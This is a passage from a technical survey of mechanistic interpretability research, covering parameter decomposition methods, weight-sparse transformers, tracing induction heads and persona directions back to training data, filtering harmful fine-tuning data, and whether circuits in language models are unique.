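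Each APD piece was as large as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings, including a value of $k$ that nobody would know in advance for a real model. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these pieces with rank-one pieces of single matrices. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, such a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Small trained networks predict each piece's importance, and the masks are random. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all three toy models and in two harder ones on which APD had failed. If a mechanism spans several matrices, researchers have to reassemble it afterwards from pieces that are active together.

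Random masks are rarely the most damaging ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks alone, a search could still find masks that made its output worse than random. Their *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), published in April 2026, therefore also trains against masks chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage.

They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. Its 24 attention and MLP matrices split into about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token position needed 205. The match with the original model depends on which pieces stay on:

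| Pieces left on | Loss on held-out text | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The difference between a loss of 2.94 and one of 2.71 is substantial, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training. Results are much worse with masks chosen to do the most harm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks and 40 after 320 steps.

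VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives, although VPD did better on tests it had not been trained for. VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available components increased eightfold, the number VPD used stayed at 6,500–7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra latents.

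### Circuits made of weight pieces

Pieces that span several attention heads can capture a mechanism that a diagram with one role per head would split up. In the model's second layer, one head mostly attends to the previous token, and other heads partly do so too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both spread over several heads and needed at nearly every position. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them.

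They also traced why the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her" with everything else off, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. With only these six active, the probability rose to 0.895.

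This explanation is incomplete, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could set the strengths of the other pieces. A circuit that had to withstand such interference needed 150 pieces, and an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the same weakness in much of the earlier circuit research, because a circuit can look far simpler than the real computation when it is tested with everything else switched off in one particular way.

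The adversarial test can also be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, inactive mechanisms add small errors that mostly cancel. An adversary can remove the negative errors and keep the positive ones, so mechanisms the model hardly uses appear necessary. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate each set of masks on many texts at once. They have not settled how much robustness to require.

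After "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with probability 0.547. Removing two MLP pieces lowered this to 0.046, and much of the probability moved to other closing symbols such as ")". The model apparently still detected an open bracket but not its type.

### Rewriting one piece by hand

A rank-one piece has separate reading and writing directions, so researchers can change its output without changing when it activates. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

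They compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained change to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the new behaviour with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10, it had fewer side effects on text near emoticons but more elsewhere. They chose the task because the model seemed to have pieces just for emoticons, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but not that it usually works well.

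### Influence is not computation

Bushnaq and colleagues drew their circuits as attribution graphs, but argue that explaining such a graph does not explain the computation. An edge shows how strongly one node influences another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The gradients used to calculate the edges can also mislead because of saturation, for instance when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

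Splitting the weights gives researchers parts that belong to the model itself, but a full explanation would also have to describe how those parts combine inside each MLP neuron, where the nonlinear function acts on their sum. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that these interactions are fairly simple.

### What counts as simple, and what it costs

The pieces also depend on how one measures simplicity. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms read along $a$ and $b$ but write along the same direction $u$. Then

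$$u a^\top + u b^\top = u\,(a + b)^\top$$

so a single rank-one piece can do both jobs. If the mechanisms are rarely active together, separating them barely changes the number of pieces needed per input. VPD therefore adds a penalty of roughly $n \log_2(1 + n)$ for a piece that is needed at $n$ positions. One piece needed at 8 positions costs 25.4, while two pieces needed at 4 positions each cost 18.6 in total, so the penalty favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

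The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. The network that predicts the importances for the 67-million-weight model has, by its stated dimensions, about 540 million weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses and leaving everything else in one large remainder. For CSS, the web page styling language, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces.

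The method was also applied to a 12-layer model, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Swapping the writing directions within two pairs of pieces made the model complete the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", with little effect on most other text. This is good evidence for those pieces, because training had not optimised them for swapping.

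The results still depend on the inputs chosen. Decomposing the four-layer model on the two import prompts gave 77 pieces, but the same prompts use 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition. One reason is that pieces which are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge. A method that minimises the number of pieces can also leave out backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had left some of these in the remainder.

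It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models, then asked a language model which of five text examples did not activate a given piece. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's pieces, the language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B. With pieces from their own method, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

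Cao and colleagues tie each piece of a weight matrix to a latent of a sparse autoencoder, so that both are active together, and train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. This gives a much more direct training signal for a large model. But they drop the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights. The method also relies again on a learned dictionary of activations, which parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

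### Training with sparse weights from the start

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train models that should be easier to untangle. After every training step they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which leaves about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream. One of the developers explains in a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that the sparsity also rules out the interference weights that superposition creates.

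Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and each connection is a single weight.

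Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This result supports the explanation more strongly than a high score on the original prompts would, because nobody had used the failure to find the circuit.

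For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser makes its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse models too inefficient to train and run to match the capability of leading models. They have also begun training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, using learned maps to translate activations between the two, but these results are preliminary.

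*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), which replicated Gao and colleagues' main results, presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the full models compute. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit severely harms performance on its task. However, a pruned network can give the right answer without following the same steps as the full one, as with the six pieces that predicted "her".

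## Tracing circuits and directions back to training data

The measurement $\phi$ in the influence functions described so far was a logit difference or the log-probability of some text. It can also be the strength of an attention head, a latent or a feature direction. The score then estimates how much each training text strengthened that part of the model.

Ordinary influence scores contain some information about mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites work on a transformer trained on two modular arithmetic tasks, where the scores reflected which circuit each example relied on. But an output usually depends on several circuits, and an influence score combines a training example's effects on all of them.

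Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to trace internal representations in image classifiers back to training data. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, they trained linear probes to detect two concepts in the activations: snakes, and transitions from fine detail to a smooth background. They then used TRAK to estimate how much each training image influenced the probes' predictions. After they removed the 10,000 highest-scoring images and retrained the networks, the probes were as accurate as before. They concluded that the networks learn a concept from many images rather than a few special ones.

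This test could easily miss a real effect. Konz and colleagues fitted new probes to each retrained network using the same labelled images as before, and a linear probe can recover many properties even from a network with random weights. They also had only 20 test images for the transitions.

### How an induction head copies

Some attention heads make a better test case, because researchers know what they do and can watch them form. Among them are the *induction heads* from the indirect-object circuit, which continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how they work. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". It depends on a second head in an earlier layer:

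1. A *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that follows an earlier "cat", and finds "sat".
3. It copies what it finds there to the current position, which raises the logit of "sat".

The same steps work for any tokens, including random ones. Researchers therefore give the model a random sequence, which it can't have memorised, twice in a row. The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

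Induction heads form early in training, during a short period when the training loss also drops suddenly. Olsson and colleagues found this in models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer.

### Scoring texts by their effect on one head

To find which texts build these heads, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, restrict the influence function to the weights of one unit $u$:

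$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla_u \phi^\top\, H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_u L(z)$$

The gradients and the Hessian now cover only that unit's weights, while $L(z)$ is still the ordinary loss on the training text. For an induction head, $\phi$ is the average amount the head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, $\phi$ is the head's average attention to the preceding token, and the calculation includes only the weights that determine attention.

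The restriction reduces the computation but leaves out effects that pass through other units. Suppose the strength of copying is $pq$, where $p$ is a weight in the previous-token head and $q$ is a weight in the induction head. If a text doubles $p$ but does not change $q$, copying doubles, yet the text's score for the induction head is 0. Chen and colleagues accept this omission because including earlier heads would make it unclear which head a text had affected.

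They tested the scores on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For each model, they scored every training text from the period in which the head formed, about a million texts for the smallest model. They then trained the model again, either ignoring the gradients from roughly the highest-scoring tenth of these texts or repeating those texts.

Ignoring the top texts delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. The results were similar for induction heads and previous-token heads.

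The texts that most helped induction heads were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, program code and lists of database entries. One was "Aczg" repeated over and over. Someone cleaning a training corpus might well delete such text as noise.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the method only finds repetition. They compared the texts it chose with others matched for subject area, randomness, and repeated two- and three-token sequences. The matched texts helped less, so the scores capture more than a simple count of repetitions would. Scoring texts only by their effect on where the head attends also worked less well than including their effect on what it copies.

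Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring texts for the smallest model and write programs that generate new examples from them. Adding these examples raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10–16% in all four models. For the 160-million-weight model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than patterns from the larger model itself (9.8% against 2.6%).

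Chen and colleagues computed scores for two larger models, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain them. The highest-scoring texts still contained repetition, though more often of a template or table layout than of exact tokens. It is plausible that these texts affected the models, but without retraining there is no evidence that they did.

### Why the final scores converged

The retrained models eventually reached similar induction scores whether Chen and colleagues had removed the top texts, repeated them or left them alone. The texts therefore affected when the induction heads formed much more than whether they formed. The similar scores suggest that the models could learn the same mechanism from the rest of the corpus, although Chen and colleagues call the top texts necessary for the heads' development.

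The distribution of scores helps to explain this. At least half of the total positive influence came from texts outside the top 10%. Helpful texts were also spread evenly over the period, with no burst just before the heads appeared. When Chen and colleagues replaced the top texts from one stage of training with those from an earlier or later stage, the replacements worked about as well.

A stricter test would remove the incentive to copy across the whole corpus. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a training method called HAPAX. The model still reads every token, but the loss omits any token that the model could predict by finding an earlier copy of the same two-token sequence. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, and a control removed the same number at random.

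| Change to training | Effect on copying |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: ignore the top tenth of texts | Slower formation, similar final score |
| Chen and colleagues: ignore a random 95% of texts during formation | The score still rises |
| Şahin and colleagues: omit random tokens from the loss | 93.5% accuracy on repeated random sequences at step 5,000, against 93.7% normally |
| Şahin and colleagues: omit tokens predictable by copying | 13.3% accuracy at step 5,000 |

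The cause of induction heads is therefore better described as repetition in the corpus than as a list of texts. A single XML file matters because it is highly repetitive, and many other files could take its place.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that induction heads form when two-token sequences recur often enough within a text and the first token reliably predicts the second. Increasing the share of training passages with such repetitions made the heads develop faster and become stronger, but did not clearly change when they began to form.

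The starting point depended instead on how much text the model saw at each step. With $B$ passages per step and $C$ tokens per passage, the number of steps before the heads emerged was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

By this formula, doubling the length of the passages reduces the number of steps by about 35%, and doubling the number of passages reduces it by about 23%. Model size made no significant difference. Ranking training texts cannot reveal causes like these, because batch size and passage length are part of the training procedure, not of any one text.

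The scores may also depend on when in training researchers compute them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one example on another can peak or change sign as a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. A text that helped to form an attention head could therefore get a low score at the end of training.

### In-context learning or just copying?

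Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict what follows. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but mainly correlations for large ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning by changing the training data. Texts that strengthened induction heads also improved a similar measure of in-context learning, and removing those texts made it worse. They describe this as direct causal evidence for the link, but acknowledge that something else may have affected both the heads and in-context learning. Repetitive texts train the whole model, so they may have improved the loss without acting through the heads.

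Another problem, which Şahin and colleagues found, is that the measure mostly reflects copying, because so many tokens in ordinary text repeat earlier ones. Their HAPAX model did badly on it but could still handle tasks where the answer was not in the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo".

On 34 such tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, apparently because the ordinary model had been benefiting from copying those answers. The main results come from one training run for each model.

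HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so it doesn't prove that the heads are irrelevant to such tasks. But together the experiments support a narrower claim than Chen and colleagues make, which is that training on their selected texts builds heads that copy, and that copying lowers the loss later in a passage. It is still unclear whether the same texts help a model learn new tasks from examples.

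### Replacing the test answer with a direction

Many behaviours have no known head or circuit. If a fine-tuned model gives cruel advice, a researcher can compute the influence of training texts on one cruel answer, but the highest-ranked texts may match its wording rather than its cruelty. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification and privacy. For this answer, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief.

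Their alternative is to choose a direction $v$ that stands for the trait and use the activation along it as $\phi$. If $a(x)$ is the activation at some layer on a test answer $x$, then $\phi = v \cdot a(x)$, and the score is

$$-\nabla\big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The directions came from work on *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and other researchers introduced in 2025. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, they compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. Adding the resulting vector to the activations strengthens the trait.

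Fine-tuning can have the same effect as steering with the vector $v$ if it changes the weights so that they add a constant multiple of $v$ to the residual stream. This may explain *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors taken from a 7-billion-parameter model early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. This gives some support to scoring fine-tuning data with a vector taken before fine-tuning.

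### From a gradient to a projection

Kowal and colleagues show how the score for a direction relates to two quicker methods. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation on the test answer with respect to the weights, and $J_z$ the same for the training text. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\big(v \cdot a(x)\big) = J_x^\top v, \qquad \nabla L(z) = J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L(z)$$

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

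$$-v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L(z)$$

The product $J_x J_z^\top$ describes how a weight change that moves the activation on the training text would move it on the test answer. Replacing this product with the identity matrix as well leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which no longer includes the test answer.

The negative gradient is the change in activation that would most quickly reduce the loss on the training response. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activation on the training response $y$ and on the response $y'$ that the model would give to the same prompt. This produces the *projection difference* that Runjin Chen's group had used with persona vectors:

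$$v \cdot \big[a(y) - a(y')\big]$$

(Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign partway through their derivation, but the last step needs it, because the loss falls in the direction opposite to its gradient.)

A still simpler method, the *vector filter*, keeps only $v \cdot a(y)$. It saves the time needed to generate $y'$, but ignores what the model already does. Two invented examples show the difference:

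| Training example | $v \cdot a(y)$ | $v \cdot a(y')$ | Projection difference | Vector filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already responds to that prompt in almost the same way. Projection difference ranks the second example higher because it would require a bigger change.

The derivation explains why the methods might agree, but not how closely. Setting $J_x J_z^\top$ to the identity assumes that whatever a model learns from one text transfers perfectly to another, but whether it does is what a researcher would want to find out. The final step is a heuristic, not an approximation with a known error.

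### Filtering harmful fine-tuning data

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods by retraining models on four datasets, each with half good examples and half bad. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one dataset, and insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong answers to maths problems in the others. After fine-tuning a model on each dataset, they ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. Another language model rated the results for malice and flattery on a scale from 0 to 100.

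For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, for example, the full dataset gave a malice score of about 1, while a small selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that some harmful examples cause far more misalignment than others, so labelling each example only as good or bad misses much of the difference.

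The quicker methods did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as malicious opinions do. They were less reliable on maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so its activation along $v$ may be small even if training on it changes the model. But projection difference did better than Concept Influence for flattery in Qwen2.5-7B on two of the datasets, and the vector filter often did well on Llama 3.1 8B.

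The time needed to score 1,000 examples varied widely:

| Method | Seconds | Needed for each training example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | A gradient |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | A gradient |
| Projection difference | 142 | Two activations and a newly generated response |
| Vector filter | 57 | One activation |

The figures for the first two methods leave out the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

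Using a direction is less certain to solve the problem of surface matches. Concept Influence still needs test answers. For both Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, Kowal and colleagues averaged the gradient over the one or five answers that showed the trait most strongly. Averaging an ordinary influence function over hundreds of varied answers should make the wording of any one of them matter less, but they do not report comparing Concept Influence with that approach.

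They also filtered OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset that is 2–3% toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but a malice score of 0.8. The malice scores are all very low, and part of the reduction may come from training on less data.

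A filter can work without the model's gradients or directions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used signals in the content of training examples to predict which ones would cause misalignment. On another real dataset, training on data filtered with these predictions added the least misalignment in all four models tested, although an ordinary classifier did equally well for one of the models. Developers who only want cleaner data may therefore not need to trace anything inside the model.

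### When the direction has two meanings

The methods take it for granted that $v$ stands for one thing. Suppose it actually combines two features, so that the activation along it is $f_A + f_B$, where A is malice and B is fiction about villains. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the influence on $v$ is also a sum:

$$\text{score}_v(z) = \text{score}_A(z) + \text{score}_B(z)$$

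A crime novel and an abusive message could then get the same score for different reasons. A text that raises A by 3 and lowers B by 3 would score 0, even though it has a large effect on malice. Removing the top-scoring texts and retraining would reduce the activation along $v$. That might look like confirmation, but we still wouldn't know which feature had changed. We would need a separate measure of the behaviour, like the ratings that Kowal and colleagues collected.

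Superposition has a similar effect even when $v$ is exactly the right direction for A. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, a text that contains only B has an activation of −0.5 along A's direction, so the vector filter would rate it as the opposite of malice. Projection difference cancels this error if the model's own response contains B to the same degree, much as a well-matched counterfactual input does in activation patching.

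A head with several functions is less of a problem for Mechanistic Data Attribution, because $\phi$ measures only one of them. For an induction head, repeated random sequences test copying, whatever else the head does. But that function may move to other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data made some induction heads much weaker and others stronger. A researcher who watched only one head could mistake its weakening for the loss of the mechanism.

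Chen and colleagues also tried SAE latents as targets. For one latent, the top-scoring texts were full of LaTeX formulas, but they did not test these texts by retraining. The score's meaning is also unclear, because they define a latent's weights as the autoencoder's weights, which did not change when the language model was trained.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, encountered the problem of mixed meanings when they tried to trace what makes a model with 3 billion weights refuse a request. They knew of no circuit for this behaviour. They fitted a linear formula that predicts refusal from 75 SAE latents, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula's coefficients.

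One latent was active on requests for conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial, but also on harmless requests to extract subject lines from company emails. The formula had to give the latent the same coefficient for both uses, and that coefficient predicted that the model would comply. A training example that changes this coefficient could be affecting either use.

Training on single examples also changed coefficients that seemed unrelated to them. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. But it also strengthened the link between descriptions of religious groups and refusal, and weakened the link between questions about copyright and refusal. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to interference between features in the model. The formula could also be partly responsible, because in a regression on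 correlated latents, a change in one latent can alter the coefficients of others.

The formula predicted refusal correctly only 64–70% of the time, so it must miss many of the model's reasons for refusing. Still, it helped people find questionable training examples. After human reviewers removed those whose main effects seemed unintended, the fine-tuned model's accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones rose from 79.5% to 84.0%. Habibi and colleagues ran this experiment once and did not compare it with removing the same number of examples at random.

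## Whether a circuit is unique and whether it shows where to edit

A faithful circuit reproduces a behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. This doesn't establish that the circuit is the only explanation of the behaviour or that it shows which part of the model to change, though people often conclude both. Another circuit might reproduce the behaviour equally well, and the best place to edit may be outside the circuit.

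### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its subnetworks by itself, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

They then tried to describe each circuit as a series of logic gates. Gates can compute XOR in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An interpretation was valid if every neuron's activations matched the values of the gate assigned to it, and the average circuit had about 536 valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables should.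 This did not produce a unique explanation either, because both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 such mappings in total.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since some circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. The test is also weaker than the usual one for language models, because it doesn't check whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a model, but that understanding how it works would require stricter criteria.

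### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in a real language model. They learned a mask over connections, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections they had already found. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits.

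Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though 93% of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the remaining circuit works only when the rest of the model is off.

Some evidence suggests that the shared connections matter. Across 20 circuits for this task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. A circuit of those 11 alone still selected the right name over 90% of the time. Overlap counts all connections equally, so it can be tiny even when circuits share the most important ones.

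Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 connections to three, and the resulting circuit was right 86.7% of the time. They run from the input through the first MLP layer to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of names it attends to. Nothing in the three-connection circuit steers the head's attention, so it should attend to all words equally, including "John" twice and "Mary" once, and lower the logit of "John" more. That would usually give the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

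Removing any one of the three connections from the full model barely changed accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits without any of the three, but only after splitting the task by the order of the names. Within each half, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could copy the name in that position. These circuits may therefore be solving an easier task.

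### What the proof assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a proof that nearly separate circuits can be equally faithful. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and leaving it out removes only that output. The proof ignores normalisation.
2. Each component has a fixed effect on the logits, whatever else the circuit contains, apart from a small error.
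3. On every prompt, the full model's favoured answer leads by at least $\gamma$, and each circuit's logits stay within $\delta$ of the full model's, where $\delta < \gamma/2$.

The third assumption guarantees the right answer because the favoured logit stays the highest even if it falls by $\delta$ and the next-highest logit rises by $\delta$.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose there are $D$ numbers to match, such as one logit difference on each of $D$ prompts. By the second assumption, a circuit's effect on these numbers is the sum of its components' effects. Divide the space of possible sums into boxes with sides of length $\delta$. If no component changes any number by more than $B$, circuits of $s$ components can fall into at most

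$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

boxes. A model with $E$ components has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of that size. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two must share a box, so their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. If one box contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so two of them must be nearly separate.

For example, there are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 components from 100. If $B = \delta$ and there are 10 numbers to match, there are $21^{10}$ boxes, or about 16.7 trillion. There are slightly fewer boxes than circuits, so at least two circuits must match, but they need not be nearly separate.

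The counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, which two useless circuits could also do. The proof assumes that they resemble the full model. The second assumption is also doubtful for a circuit that omits 96% of the connections, because backup heads change their output when other heads are removed. The argument also works only for small tests. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers in total, which allow $2^{156}$ circuits, while the formula gives at least $2^D$ boxes when $D$ numbers are compared. It can therefore guarantee a match on fewer than 156 numbers, but a single prompt has 50,257 logits.

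Chen and colleagues attribute the result to superposition, but in this proof the word means only that contributions add up, and the proof never requires more features than dimensions. Their experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that a real model has several faithful circuits than the proof is.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive testing to pretrained language models by limiting it to small groups of neurons. The models answered questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is "Simba" and the answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step, such as who the main character is. This made the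 model prefer the intermediate step to the right answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while the same replacement in 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, four, seven or eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

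This was much more common when the model was unsure. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4 (a lead of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1), but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is unreliable.

Simple arithmetic could explain the pattern, because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, so the 12 contain two separate groups that can each do so. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. A group can therefore look more necessary just because the model is more confident. Even then, there may be alternatives among the neurons outside the selected 12.

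### Different circuits, one computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. They used ACDC to find circuits for copying repeated sequences in five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Circuits for different bands shared 37–76% of their connections, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more.

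They then added the connections found for only one band to the core that all bands shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the connections' own band, so these connections were not specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

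A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The model had to choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. The added connections helped 94–99% as much on other bands as on their own.

To check that the test could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and to take it from a memorised table after another. Connections specific to one method did not help with the other. This supports the test, although these models were much simpler than Pythia and had been built to contain separate mechanisms.

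ACDC can find several circuits for one computation because small changes in the data can alter which of two sufficient routes it keeps, as with the OR gate. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the models contain several independent routes. They also varied only word frequency, whereas Chen and colleagues pushed the circuits to differ.

### Results that depend on the analyst

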